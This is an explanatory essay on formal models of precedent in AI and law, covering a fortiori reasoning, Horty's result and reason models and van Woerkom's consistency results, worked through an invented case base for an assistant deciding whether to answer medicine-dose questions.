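# Forced and permitted outcomes: what a set of decided examples settles and what it leaves open

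## Deciding new cases from old ones

A precedent is a past decision that later decisions have to be consistent with. Under a doctrine called *stare decisis*, courts in common law countries normally follow earlier courts' decisions on questions of law. Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, gives the usual reasons for the practice: people can predict how courts will treat their claims, similar people get similar treatment, and judges don't have to reason through every question afresh. Schools, insurers and parents also stick to their own earlier decisions, less formally but for much the same reasons.

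A set of past decisions usually settles some new cases and leaves others open, and somebody still has to choose the outcome of the open ones. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computational models of legal reasoning, have developed formal models that specify exactly which cases are settled and which are open.

### A fortiori arguments

A teacher accepts a late essay from a pupil who had been ill, even though the pupil gave her no warning. A week later, a second pupil who had also been ill hands in a late essay, but he did warn her. If the teacher refuses his essay, she owes him an explanation, and it is hard to see what it could be. Every reason for accepting the first pupil's essay applies to his as well, and the only reason against it, the lack of warning, does not. This kind of argument is called *a fortiori*, "all the more so".

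A third pupil hands in an essay late. She warned the teacher, but she had been moving house and was not ill. Her case resembles the first one, but the teacher has never ruled on whether moving house is as good an excuse as illness. The teacher may well accept the essay, but her earlier decision does not oblige her to.

Roth illustrates the same contrast with disputes about dismissal, drawing on Dutch employment cases. Suppose an employee wants a judge to void his dismissal and cites an earlier case in which a judge did so. Colleagues held both employees in high esteem, but only the new dismissal harmed the working atmosphere. Someone who argues from resemblance must decide whether the shared esteem matters more than the difference in atmosphere, which the earlier case does not settle. If instead the only difference were that the new employee had his colleagues' esteem and the earlier one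 did not, that difference would help the new employee. It would then follow from the comparison alone that the judge should void his dismissal.

A later judge doesn't have to weigh the reasons again because the earlier judge already did. Van Woerkom (2025) explains in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that nobody has numbers for how strongly each consideration supports an outcome, which makes it difficult to compare the reasons for an outcome with the reasons against it. But once a decision-maker has ruled that one bundle of reasons outweighs another, a larger version of the winning bundle should also outweigh a smaller version of the losing one. This doesn't require counting reasons. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) warn against counting them in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, since one consideration may easily outweigh several, and the number of considerations depends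 partly on how the analyst divides up the facts.

The argument works only for people who already agree on which facts matter and which side each one favors. In Roth's example, two dismissal cases are identical except that in the new one the employee insulted a superior. The earlier decision voided the dismissal, and it settles the new case only if the insult doesn't matter. Interaction between facts seems to be a deeper problem. For someone deciding whether to go jogging, heat and rain might each count one way alone and the other way together. Horty and Bench-Capon reply that the combination should be listed as a separate consideration. This saves the principle but makes the list demanding to write.

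### The terms, on an invented example

In this invented example, an AI assistant receives a question about the dose of a medicine and must either answer or decline. Its designers have settled on six facts that bear on the choice, and they have decided two cases. Real questions about medicines involve far more facts.

| | Factor | Favours | Precedent 1 | Precedent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The user is a verified clinician | answering | present | absent |
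| A2 | The figure is in the public leaflet | answering | present | absent |
| A3 | A carer needs the figure tonight | answering | absent | present |
| W1 | There are signs of self-harm | declining | absent | present |
| W2 | A small overdose is dangerous | declining | present | present |
| W3 | The user wants to get round a prescriber's limit | declining | absent | absent |
| | **Outcome** | | answered | declined |
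| | **Reason given** | | A1 | W1 |

Each of the six facts is a *factor*, meaning that it is either present or absent and always counts for the same side. In a lawsuit the two sides are the plaintiff and the defendant, but here they are answering and declining. A *fact situation* is a list of the factors present in a case, without its outcome. Six factors give 2⁶ = 64 possible fact situations.

"Absent" means the fact does not hold. Van Woerkom points out that a missing factor could equally mean that nobody knows whether it holds, and he extends the models to handle partial descriptions. This problem arises in practice, because an assistant can seldom be certain that a user shows no signs of self-harm. For now, we assume all six facts are known.

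A *precedent* is a fact situation together with the outcome it received and, in some models, the reason for that outcome. In Precedent 1, a verified clinician asked for a figure from the public leaflet about a medicine that is dangerous even in a small overdose. The assistant answered because the user was a clinician. In Precedent 2, a carer needed a figure the same night for a medicine with the same overdose risk, and there were signs of self-harm. The assistant declined because of those signs. These two precedents make up the *case base*, the finite set of precedents that new decisions must respect.

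An outcome is *forced* when deciding the other way would contradict the case base. Models differ over what counts as a contradiction. The plainest test is the a fortiori one, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) puts in a single sentence: a precedent forces its outcome on a new case if every difference between the two leaves the new case at least as strong for that outcome. (The ordering of situations by strength that this relies on needs a definition of its own.)

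A question with A1, A2, A3 and W2 differs from Precedent 1 only in that a carer now needs the figure tonight. This favours answering, so answering is forced, and an assistant that declined would contradict Precedent 1. A question with W1, W2 and W3 and no factor for answering differs from Precedent 2 in that it involves no carer and includes an attempt to get round a prescriber's limit. Both differences favour declining, so declining is forced.

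Suppose a verified clinician shows signs of self-harm while asking about a medicine that is harmless in a small overdose, and the figure is not in the leaflet. Only A1 and W1 apply. Precedent 1 does not settle this case, because there the user showed no signs of self-harm and the figure was in the leaflet. Precedent 2 does not settle it either, because its user was not a clinician and the medicine was more dangerous. Neither outcome is forced, so the situation is *undecided*.

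An outcome is *permitted* when the opposite outcome is not forced. In an undecided situation, neither outcome is forced, so both are permitted. If a case base forces only one outcome, that outcome is the only permitted one. A case base is *consistent* if it never forces both outcomes in the same situation. The two dose precedents are consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a small example of an inconsistent case base, in which one case goes to the plaintiff and another, with more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant, goes to the defendant. The first case can then force a third to go to the plaintiff while the second forces it to go to the defendant.

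In these models, "permitted" means only that no decided case in a particular case base rules the outcome out. In ordinary speech, the word also suggests that somebody has considered the matter and approved. For example, the two precedents permit the assistant to answer a clinician who shows signs of self-harm, because no case decided so far rules this out, even though most people would probably want the assistant to be very careful.

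Suppose the designers add a third precedent, in which A1, A2 and W1 were present and the assistant declined. The undecided question has the same factor for declining and fewer for answering, so declining is now forced and answering is no longer permitted, although nothing about the clinician or the medicine has changed. The designers could instead have added a case with A1, W1 and W2 in which the assistant answered, which would have forced an answer to the same question. Either addition would be consistent with the first two precedents. Van Woerkom shows that, under the a fortiori test, a forced outcome stays forced as cases are added, so new cases can remove permissions but never restore them.

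### Where the models come from

The practice of describing cases by factors goes back to HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. HYPO produced arguments about trade secrets, which are hard to define precisely, so lawyers argue from factors such as how many outsiders knew the information or how much effort its owner spent developing it. Given a new dispute, the program cited a precedent for one side, pointed out differences for the other side, and then rebutted them. A successor, CATO, taught law students to argue this way and grouped factors under more general legal issues. Roth saw a gap in this work, which reproduced the moves lawyers make but did not address whether a conclusion follows. A program like HYPO could have argued both for and against answering the clinician's question without establishing whether either outcome was forced.

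Prakken and Sartor (1998), in *Modelling reasoning with precedents in a formal dialogue game*, moved towards drawing conclusions from precedents. They turned a precedent into two conflicting rules, one built from the factors on each side, and a statement of which rule takes priority. Precedent 1 would yield a rule for answering based on A1 and A2, a rule for declining based on W2, and a statement that the first takes priority. Their game has two players, but Prakken makes clear in his lecture slides, *Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents*, that its purpose is to test a claim, not to model a realistic dispute. Roth's own theory, from 2003, lets a decision-maker follow a settled case when the new case supports the conclusion at least as strongly.

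According to van Woerkom, the philosopher John Horty isolated the same principle in the same period, in papers of 2004 and 2011. His very compact version is the *result model*, in which precedents bind only through their facts and outcomes. Horty also developed the *reason model*, in which the reason stated in a precedent binds as well. Horty and Bench-Capon explain that he did so partly because the earlier formal accounts all amounted to a fortiori reasoning, while courts also draw conclusions from precedents that do not settle the new case in that way. The "reason given" row in the table matters only to the reason model.

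Critics have doubted that the result model describes what common law courts do. Van Woerkom acknowledges this criticism but argues that the model remains useful as an account of a fortiori reasoning in general, including for software that learns from examples.

### Why this matters for specifying AI systems by example

Developers often show an AI system what they want by giving it examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model's training data to a court's precedents, because both supply past patterns to extend to situations nobody foresaw. Caputo also asks what happens when several extensions fit the past equally well. A judge then turns to considerations such as justice or policy. A language model will also produce some output, but the examples alone do not determine which.

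Even a single decided case can fit rules that disagree about new cases. In Roth's example, a judge upheld the dismissal of a steel welder who had caused considerable damage and committed a serious act of violence. The decision fits a rule that requires both damage and violence for dismissal, but it also fits one that requires only damage. These rules disagree about an employee who breaks a machine and harms nobody. Requiring new cases to resemble old ones does not help much, because someone still has to judge the resemblance. In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), a person or an AI system picks out earlier cases with "substantially similar circumstances", and must therefore decide how much each similarity and difference matters.

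A developer can use the distinction between forced and merely permitted outcomes to work out which behaviour a set of examples settles. The distinction also separates two kinds of failure that would look much alike in a log of complaints. If the assistant declines the question with A1, A2, A3 and W2, it has contradicted Precedent 1, and the developer should look for the fault in the assistant. If it answers the clinician who shows signs of self-harm, it has contradicted neither precedent. The developer may be appalled by that answer, but the remedy is a new precedent, because more training on the existing two would not settle the case.

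An assistant can still depart from the outcomes its examples force. Van Woerkom says explicitly that the result model is intended as a standard for decisions, not a way of making them. He applies it to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If COMPAS rates a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no high-school diploma as high risk, it should give the same rating to anyone without a diploma who is 20 or younger and has at least two prior offences. Van Woerkom proposes counting how often a system's decisions violate such constraints, which requires only the decisions and the facts behind them, not access to the system's inner workings.

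## A fortiori constraint: the result model

The result model defines the a fortiori test precisely enough that anyone with a list of factors and a set of precedents can count the situations each precedent settles.

### The strength order

A new situation is at least as strong for answering as an old one if it has every factor for answering that the old one had, and no factor for declining that the old one lacked. For declining, the two kinds of factor swap roles. Van Woerkom credits this *strength order* to Horty. Horty's general version also covers graded facts such as age, and requires the new situation to be at least as strong on each fact separately.

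In set notation, let A(F) be the factors for answering in a situation F, and W(F) the factors for declining. Then F is at least as strong for answering as G when

A(G) ⊆ A(F) and W(F) ⊆ W(G),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Two simple facts follow. If F is at least as strong as G, and G is at least as strong as H, then F is at least as strong as H. Also, F is at least as strong as G for answering exactly when G is at least as strong as F for declining, because both statements come down to the same two inclusions.

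The order leaves many pairs unranked. For example, the question from the clinician who shows signs of self-harm is not at least as strong for answering as Precedent 1, so Precedent 1 did not settle it. Precedent 1 is not at least as strong for answering as the clinician's question either, because Precedent 1 has W2 and the question does not. The order does not determine whether self-harm is worse than a dangerous overdose.

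A precedent forces its outcome in every situation that is at least as strong for that outcome as the precedent's own. A case base forces an outcome if at least one of its precedents does. Two precedents that each fall one factor short of forcing an outcome in a new case don't force it together either.

### How many situations one precedent settles

Precedent 1 forces answering when A1 and A2 are present and W1 and W3 are absent. A3 and W2 can each be present or absent, since adding A3 or removing W2 would strengthen the case for answering, so this precedent settles four situations. Precedent 2 forces declining when W1 and W2 are present and A1 and A2 are absent, with A3 and W3 free, which settles four more. The two groups don't overlap, so the case base settles 8 of the 64 situations and leaves 56 undecided.

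The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose P factors could support the winning side and Q could oppose it, and a precedent had x supporting and y opposing factors present. A new situation must have all x of the supporting factors. It must also lack the Q − y opposing factors that the precedent lacked. Everything else is free, namely the P − x supporting factors that were absent and the y opposing factors that were present. The precedent therefore forces its outcome in 2^(P − x + y) situations out of 2^(P + Q), which is a share of

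2^−(x + Q − y).

The exponent is the number of conditions a new situation has to meet, and each condition halves the share. For Precedent 1 the exponent is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the share is 1/16, or 4 of the 64 situations.

| Factors present when the assistant answered | Conditions | Situations forced |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, and nothing against | 6 | 1 |
| A1, A2 against W2 (Precedent 1) | 4 | 4 |
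| A1 against W1, W2 | 2 | 16 |
| A1 against W1, W2, W3 | 1 | 32 |

An easy case settles almost nothing. When every factor favours answering and none favours declining, no other situation is as strong, so the decision applies only to exact repetitions of itself. If the assistant instead answers a clinician's question when all three factors for declining are present and A1 is the only factor for answering, it must answer every question from a clinician, which is half of all situations. (A developer who can choose which cases to decide might pick hard ones for this reason.)

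The share does not depend on P. If the designers add a seventh factor that favours answering, both the number of situations and the number that Precedent 1 settles double, so the share stays at 1/16. If they instead add a factor that favours declining, and it was absent from Precedent 1, then Precedent 1 settles only questions that also lack that factor, and the share falls to 1/32.

The shares of several precedents can be added only where the precedents don't overlap. In the possible third precedent from earlier, A1, A2 and W1 were present and the assistant declined. That precedent forces declining whenever W1 is present and A3 is absent, which covers 16 situations. Precedent 2 already covers two of these, so together they force declining in 18 situations, not 20. The four situations that Precedent 1 settles bring the total settled to 22 of 64.

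### Consistency and completeness

Van Woerkom proves that a case base can be tested for consistency by comparing its precedents with one another. This avoids checking every possible situation to see whether both outcomes are forced there, and the number of situations doubles with each added factor. Suppose an answered precedent G and a declined precedent H both force their outcomes on some situation F. Then F is at least as strong for answering as G. F is also at least as strong for declining as H, which means that H is at least as strong for answering as F, and therefore at least as strong for answering as G. So G forces answering in H, where the assistant declined. Any conflict over a situation therefore implies a conflict between two precedents. A case base of a thousand precedents requires at most 250,000 comparisons of an answered case with a declined one, however many factors there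 are.

Suppose someone adds to the dose example a precedent in which A1, A2, A3 and W2 were present and the assistant declined, contradicting Precedent 1. The new precedent forces declining in all 32 situations with W2. In two of them, Precedent 1 also forces answering; in the other 30, only declining is forced. Precedent 1 still forces only answering in two situations without W2, and the remaining 30 situations are undecided. A contradiction in a case base affects only the situations where the conflicting precedents overlap. Van Woerkom contrasts this with classical logic, in which contradictory statements imply every statement.

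A case base is *complete* if it forces at least one outcome in every situation. Two precedents can be enough. Suppose the assistant answered when A1 was the only factor for answering and all three factors for declining were present, and declined when A2 and A3 were present with no factors for declining. The first decision forces answering in every situation with A1, and the second forces declining in every situation without it. Together they settle all 64 situations consistently, but they amount to the rule "answer clinicians and nobody else", which few designers would want.

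With graded facts, completeness may be impossible. Van Woerkom describes people by age and number of prior offences and assumes that being younger and having more priors both point towards a high risk of reoffending. The model sets no upper limit on age or priors, so any finite set of labelled people leaves some cases open. For example, someone a year older than the oldest person labelled high-risk, with one more prior than anyone labelled low-risk, is too old for any high-risk precedent to apply and has too many priors for any low-risk one.

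If a case base is consistent and complete, it assigns exactly one outcome to each situation and can work as a classifier by itself. Otherwise, the remaining situations have to be decided by some other means. Van Woerkom mentions a Dutch national police system that uses the model to classify web shops, with a human involved in the decisions.

### Adding precedents, and landmarks

A forced outcome stays forced as cases are added, because the precedent that forces it is still there and the strength order hasn't changed. This property, called *monotonicity*, means that adding good decisions can't correct a bad one. The bad precedent keeps forcing its outcome until someone removes it, and adding a good precedent that conflicts with it makes the case base inconsistent.

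Some precedents add nothing to what the others already force. Suppose the designers record a case in which A1, W1 and W2 were present and the assistant answered. This case forces answering in all 16 situations with A1 and without W3, including the four that Precedent 1 settled, so deleting Precedent 1 would now change nothing. Van Woerkom calls a precedent a *landmark* if the other precedents do not already force its outcome, so Precedent 1 was a landmark until the designers added the harder case.

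The landmarks alone force everything that the whole case base forces. If a precedent that settles a situation is not a landmark, another precedent forces the first one's outcome and, by the chaining property of the strength order, also settles the situation. If the second precedent is not a landmark either, the same step applies to it. The resulting chain can't return to an earlier precedent unless the case base contains duplicates, which van Woerkom deletes beforehand. Since the case base is finite, the chain must end at a landmark that settles the original situation.

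A landmark can be wrong, because it only has to be new relative to the other precedents. For example, the declined case with A1, A2, A3 and W2 contradicts Precedent 1, but it is still a landmark because Precedent 2 doesn't force declining there.

### Forced outcomes are the unanimous ones

Another way to ask what a set of precedents settles is to look at every complete policy the assistant could follow. A policy, or *classification*, picks answering or declining in each of the 64 situations. The only classifications that count are those that agree with the precedents and respect the strength order. A classification respects the order if, whenever it gives an outcome in one situation, it gives the same outcome in every situation at least as strong for that outcome. An outcome looks settled in a situation if all the remaining classifications give it there.

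For a consistent case base, this test picks out exactly the forced outcomes. The proof of one direction is short. If a precedent forces answering in F, every remaining classification agrees with the precedents, so it answers in the precedent's own situation. It also respects the order, so it answers in F too.

For the other direction, suppose the case base doesn't force answering in F. It is enough to find one remaining classification that declines there. Let the assistant answer wherever the case base forces answering, and decline everywhere else. This classification has the required properties:

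- It agrees with the answered precedents, since each precedent forces its outcome in its own situation.
- It agrees with the declined precedents. The case base is consistent, so it doesn't force answering in any of them.
- It respects the order for answering. A situation at least as strong for answering as one where answering is forced also has answering forced.
- It respects the order for declining. Suppose it declined in G but answered in some situation H that is at least as strong for declining. Then G would be at least as strong for answering as H, answering would be forced in G, and the assistant would have answered there.

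So the classification declines in F, and the vote for answering is not unanimous. The same argument with the outcomes exchanged covers declining.

In the dose example, the classification built in the proof describes a cautious assistant that answers in 4 situations and declines in 60. The opposite classification declines only in the 4 situations where it must and answers in the other 60. Both agree with the two precedents and respect the order, but they disagree in all 56 undecided situations. Testing an assistant on the precedents alone would not distinguish between the two.

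Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove a closely related theorem in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. They show that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier that respects the order reproduces all its precedents, and that a new decision is compatible with a consistent case base exactly when some such classifier reproduces both its precedents and the new decision. An outcome is therefore forced when no order-respecting classifier can fit the precedents and give the opposite outcome. Their classifiers may also return "indeterminate", which an assistant that has to either answer or decline cannot do. They prove the theorem for the reason model and obtain the result model as a special case.

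### Examples need a prior assumption

The two precedents alone do not settle the eight situations, as an argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell shows. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), he considered a learner with no preconceptions, which treats every possible classification as a candidate and discards one only when it disagrees with an example.

If this learner has the two dose precedents but not the strength order, 2⁶² of the 2⁶⁴ ways to classify the 64 situations fit the precedents. For any situation other than the two precedents, these classifications can be grouped into pairs that differ only in whether that situation is answered or declined. The vote on it therefore splits exactly in half, even for the question with A1, A2, A3 and W2, where answering seemed obviously right. More examples wouldn't help, because even with 63 situations decided, the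 vote on the last would be one against one.

Mitchell concluded that a learner can only memorise its examples unless it has some basis besides those examples for preferring one generalisation to another. He called such a basis a *bias*, which is a neutral term here.

In the result model, the bias is the strength order. It breaks the symmetry because a classification that respects the order often has a twin that doesn't. Even before anyone decides a case, the order leaves only 7,828,354 of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) classifications. This is one of the Dedekind numbers, which count classifications of this kind. The two precedents then settle eight situations instead of two. The extra six come from combining the precedents with the designers' prior judgment about which side each factor favours.

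That judgment can be wrong. In the list, A1 always favours answering, which seems sensible when a clinician asks about a patient. But a clinician may have easier access to medicines, so when W1 is also present, being a clinician might be a reason for more caution. Suppose the assistant once answered a carer's question despite signs of self-harm. The model then requires it to answer an otherwise identical question from someone who is also a clinician. The jogger example has the same problem with heat and rain. The case base would still be consistent, so checking it for contradictions would not reveal the mistake.

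### Is the constraint too weak to matter?

An objection associated with the legal philosopher Larry Alexander is that a fortiori constraint hardly constrains anyone. A new dispute almost always differs from the earlier one in some way that favours the side that lost, so a judge who dislikes a precedent can nearly always avoid following it. Horty developed the factor-based strength order partly in reply.

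A calculation gives the objection some support. A factor that supports the precedent's outcome breaks the a fortiori argument only if it is present in the precedent and absent in the new situation. An opposing factor breaks it only in the reverse case. If the precedent and the new situation are chosen at random, that is one of four equally likely combinations for each factor, so each leaves the argument intact with probability 3/4. With n factors, the chance that the precedent binds is (3/4)ⁿ, which is about 18 per cent for six factors and about 0.3 per cent for 20.

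This matters because people use precedents to predict decisions. In *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, a translation of their essay on judges as makers of rules, Alexander and Sherwin (2010) argue that people often can't act well unless they know what others will do, and that consistent courts make this easier. They therefore favour a *rule model*, in which a court announces a rule and later courts apply it even against their own best judgment. Suppose the designers had decided Precedent 1 by announcing the rule "answer verified clinicians". The rule would settle all 32 situations with A1, whereas the result model settles four. It would also require the assistant to answer a clinician who shows signs of self-harm and wants to get round a prescriber's limit, a case the designers may not have had in mind. Alexander and Sherwin accept that rules sometimes give wrong results. They think judges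 who weigh everything afresh would do worse overall, partly because the parties in the courtroom are much more vivid to a judge than the distant people relying on the law. In a later survey, *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, Alexander (2011) concludes that only one of the three models of precedent he examines is both constraining and coherent.

One reply is that most differences between disputes are irrelevant. Alexander and Sherwin are right that the circumstances of two disputes are never identical, but the result model recognises only the differences on the list of factors, and of these only the ones that favour the losing side. Precedent 1 still binds an assistant if the new question arrived on a Tuesday, or if the medicine is less dangerous. I think this reply is sound as long as the list stays fixed. If judges may add a new opposing factor whenever they want to avoid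 a precedent, the reply no longer answers the objection.

The arithmetic also treats cases as if they arrived at random, but real cases tend to cluster. Van Woerkom tested the model on several datasets, treating each row as a precedent and using logistic regression to determine which way each feature counted. A landmark is a case whose outcome no other case in the dataset forces, so the fewer landmarks there are, the more often the constraint applies. A case counts as consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome.

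| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Cases whose outcome another case forces | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (hypothetical samples) | 8,124 | 23 | 99.7% | 100% |
| University admission (partly synthetic) | 500 | 90 | 82% | 91.2% |
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 14% | 95.6% |
| COMPAS (real people, whether they reoffended) | 5,873 | 88 | 98.5% | 8.1% |

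The mushroom data are a clear counterexample to the claim that almost any case can be distinguished, since 23 precedents constrain as much as more than eight thousand do. The phone company data fit Alexander's picture much better, with most cases bound by no other case with the same outcome. In the COMPAS data, the constraint applies to nearly every case but mostly produces conflicts. For about 92 per cent of the people, some other case forces the opposite outcome. These conflicts count less against the constraint than they seem to, because the data record what people went on to do, and nobody was trying to keep those outcomes consistent. Still, this is the only dataset here about real people, and it gives little support to either side. How much a fortiori constraint achieves seems to depend heavily on the domain and on how people describe its cases.

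Alexander and Sherwin also argue that a precedent adds nothing to the reasons that justified it. They agree that if those reasons apply at least as strongly to a new case, the court should decide it the same way, but because of the reasons rather than the precedent. If the earlier decision was a mistake, they see no merit in repeating it merely to treat the two litigants equally. This argument is strongest where a later judge can tell whether the earlier decision was right. Where nobody can tell, the earlier decision still provides a weighing of the reasons, which the reasons alone did not.

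Alexander and Sherwin say that the rules courts announce also leave some cases unresolved, so moving to their model would reduce the range of undecided cases but not eliminate it.

The unanimity proof limits the force of the weakness objection against the result model. In each of the 56 undecided dose situations, a classification can either answer or decline and still fit both precedents and respect the order. Anyone who claims that Precedent 1 settles the question of the clinician who shows signs of self-harm must therefore be relying on something else, such as an announced rule, a stated reason or a judgment of similarity, and has to defend it on its own merits.

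## Stated reasons: the reason model

The result model doesn't use the reasons recorded with the two dose precedents. In Precedent 1, the designers cited only that the user was a verified clinician (A1), not that the figure was in the public leaflet (A2). The result model doesn't distinguish between these two facts, so Precedent 1 doesn't settle what happens when a clinician asks about an equally dangerous medicine whose figure is not in the leaflet. The designers might object that they settled this case when they said that being a clinician was enough.

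Horty's reason model accepts the reasons given for past decisions as stated. Horty developed it from an earlier proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) restates the model and then tests it.

### From decisions to a ranking

A *reason* is a set of one or more factors that all favour the same side. A precedent now has three parts: a fact situation, an outcome and the reason given for that outcome. The stated reason may include only factors that were present in the case and favoured the winning side. In Precedent 1, the assistant could not have given a carer's need for the figure tonight as its reason for answering, because no carer was involved.

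Each decision ranks some reasons above others. The stated reason outranks every opposing reason that was present in the case. Any larger reason that includes the stated one outranks them too, on the assumption that extra support never weakens a reason. In symbols, suppose the assistant answered in situation F and gave the reason R. Then a reason V for answering outranks a reason U for declining whenever

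R ⊆ V and U ⊆ W(F),

where W(F) is again the set of factors for declining in F. For a decision to decline, the two sides swap roles.

Precedent 1 therefore ranks both {A1} and {A1, A3} above {W2}. Precedent 2 ranks {W1} above {A3}. Neither decision compares A1 with W1.

By citing only A1, the designers imply that it would have outweighed W2 even if the figure had not been in the leaflet. Under the result model, their decision implies only that A1 and A2 together outweigh W2. Most arguments about the reason model concern whether to infer the stronger claim from a decision-maker's choice of words.

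Two decisions conflict if one ranks a first reason above a second and the other ranks the second above the first. A case base is consistent if its ranking contains no such conflict. Anyone deciding a new case must state a reason, or *ground*, for the outcome. The decision is permitted on that ground if adding it to a consistent case base leaves the ranking free of conflict. An outcome is forced if no ground for the opposite outcome passes this test. (Mullins calls such an outcome "required".)

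Applying the test doesn't require writing out the whole ranking. Suppose the assistant answered one question for reason R and declined another for reason S. These decisions conflict exactly when R was also present in the declined case and S was also present in the answered case, because the first decision then ranks R above S and the second ranks S above R. If either reason was missing from the other case, the decisions didn't both rank R against S, so they can't conflict.

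This shortcut is also safer when the case base already contains a contradiction. Under the definition as stated, no new decision would then be permitted, because adding a case never removes an existing conflict, and so every outcome would count as forced in every situation. Comparing the new decision with each precedent separately limits the contradiction's effect to situations where the conflicting precedents apply, as in the result model.

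### One outcome, several grounds

A proposed ground is barred if some precedent decided for the other side has a stated reason that is present in the new situation, and that precedent also contained every factor in the proposed ground. The same outcome can therefore be permitted on one ground and barred on another.

Mullins illustrates this with an airline that refused to carry a passenger's crocodile. The crocodile was in a cage or on a leash, but it posed a safety or hygiene risk, and the court ruled for that reason that the airline did not discriminate. Another passenger then complains that the airline refused his assistance dog, which is also restrained and also poses a risk. The court has already ranked risk above restraint, so it can't rule for him on the ground that the dog is restrained. It can still rule for him on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which nobody has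 weighed against risk before.

In the dose example, suppose a verified clinician shows signs of self-harm while asking about a medicine that is dangerous in a small overdose, and a carer needs the figure tonight. The factors present are A1, A3, W1 and W2.

| Outcome | Ground | Permitted? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A3 | no | W1 outweighed A3 in Precedent 2 |
| Answer | A1 | yes | no precedent ranks W1 or W2 above A1 |
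| Answer | A1 and A3 | yes | no precedent ranks W1 or W2 above the pair |
| Decline | W2 | no | A1 outweighed W2 in Precedent 1 |
| Decline | W1 | yes | no precedent ranks A1 or A3 and A1 together above W1 |
| Decline | W1 and W2 | yes | no precedent ranks A1 or A3 and A1 together above the pair |

The assistant may either answer or decline, but each outcome has a ground that the assistant may not use to justify it. Judged only by its outcome, a decision to decline because of the overdose risk would be acceptable. The reason model counts it as a mistake, which matters for later cases because the stated ground would become part of the ranking.

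### How many more situations the reasons settle

To find out whether an outcome is forced, we only need to test the largest ground for the opposite outcome, which contains all the factors on that side. If a precedent bars the largest ground, it also bars every smaller one, because the smaller ground contains only factors that lost in the same precedent. So a precedent forces answering when the new situation contains the precedent's stated reason and has no factor for declining that the precedent lacked. The same rule holds for declining, with the sides swapped.

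Precedent 1 now forces answering whenever A1 is present and W1 and W3 are absent. A2, A3 and W2 can each be present or absent, which gives eight situations, up from four under the result model, which also required A2. Precedent 2 forces declining whenever W1 is present and A1 and A2 are absent, which also gives eight situations, up from four. The two groups don't overlap, so the stated reasons raise the number of forced outcomes from 8 to 16 of the 64 situations and leave 48 undecided.

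The gain has a simple formula. Suppose x of the winning side's factors were present in a precedent and its stated reason contains r of them. The result model requires a new situation to have all x factors, but the reason model requires only r. The other x − r may be present or absent, so the precedent settles

2^(x − r)

times as many situations as before. For each dose precedent, x is 2 and r is 1, so the number doubles. If five factors had supported the outcome and the designers had cited one, the precedent would settle 16 times as many. If they cite every supporting factor, the gain is 1 and the two models agree.

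The two models differ on a clinician's question about a dangerous medicine whose figure isn't in the leaflet (A1, W2). Under the result model, the case is undecided because it lacks A2. Under the reason model, answering is forced, because W2 is the only factor for declining and A1 outranks it under Precedent 1. An assistant that declined would contradict the reason the designers gave, even if it had never contradicted an outcome.

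The case of the clinician who shows signs of self-harm while asking about a harmless medicine (A1, W1) stays undecided. Declining because of W1 is consistent with Precedent 1, where W1 was absent, and answering because of A1 is consistent with Precedent 2, where A1 was absent.

These counts assume that the assistant can decide for a side with no factors in its favour by giving an empty ground. If the designers required every ground to contain at least one factor, six more situations would be settled. For example, the assistant would have to answer when A2 was the only factor present, because it would have no ground for declining. No precedent would force that result. A situation with no factors would be a problem, because neither outcome would have a ground.

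In the calculation with randomly chosen cases, stated reasons also make a precedent more likely to bind. With 20 factors, the result model gave a chance of about 0.3 per cent that a precedent binds. Suppose ten factors favour each side and the precedent's reason is a single factor. A random situation contains that factor half the time, and each of the ten opposing factors leaves the precedent intact with probability 3/4. The chance is therefore ½ × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent, which is roughly nine times as high but still low. A stated reason removes some conditions on the winning side's factors but none on the losing side's, so a new opposing factor still frees the later decision-maker. The reason model therefore weakens but doesn't remove Alexander's objection that precedents hardly constrain anyone.

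### Following and distinguishing

A precedent *applies* to a new situation when its stated reason is present there. A court that cannot overrule an applicable precedent can either *follow* it, by deciding the same way, or *distinguish* it, by deciding the other way on a ground that includes at least one opposing factor the earlier case lacked. If the new situation contains no such factor, the court must follow the precedent. Mullins notes that a precedent with a long stated reason applies less often, so later courts may not need to distinguish it.

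Both dose precedents apply to the clinician who shows signs of self-harm, since A1 and W1 are both present. The assistant has to follow one and distinguish the other. If it answers, it follows Precedent 1 and distinguishes Precedent 2 by pointing out that the user is a clinician. If it declines, it follows Precedent 2 and distinguishes Precedent 1 by pointing to the signs of self-harm.

Whichever option the assistant chooses, its decision adds to the ranking. If it declines because of W1, the new precedent ranks {W1} above {A1}. Declining is then forced whenever W1 is present and A2 and A3 are absent. Precedent 2 had already settled four of these eight situations, so the number of settled situations rises from 16 to 20. Answering because of A1 would also have raised it to 20, but would have settled a different set. Distinguishing a precedent avoids its effect in one case but leaves fewer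 situations open afterwards.

After a decision to decline, W1 outranks A1 in one case and A3 in another. If a later question has A1, A3 and W1, the assistant can't give A1 alone or A3 alone as its reason for answering, but it can give both together. The model leaves open the possibility that two considerations that each lost to a third might outweigh it in combination.

### The same limits, described as rules

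Many legal theorists would describe these decisions without mentioning a ranking. On their account, a precedent lays down a rule, and a later court that distinguishes the precedent narrows the rule so that it no longer covers the new case. This raises an obvious worry about how a rule can bind courts that are free to change it. Broughton (2019), in *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint*, credits the legal philosopher Joseph Raz with two conditions that limit what a later court can do:

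- It may only add conditions to the rule, so that the rule covers fewer cases.
- The narrowed rule must still support the outcome of every earlier case in which a court applied it.

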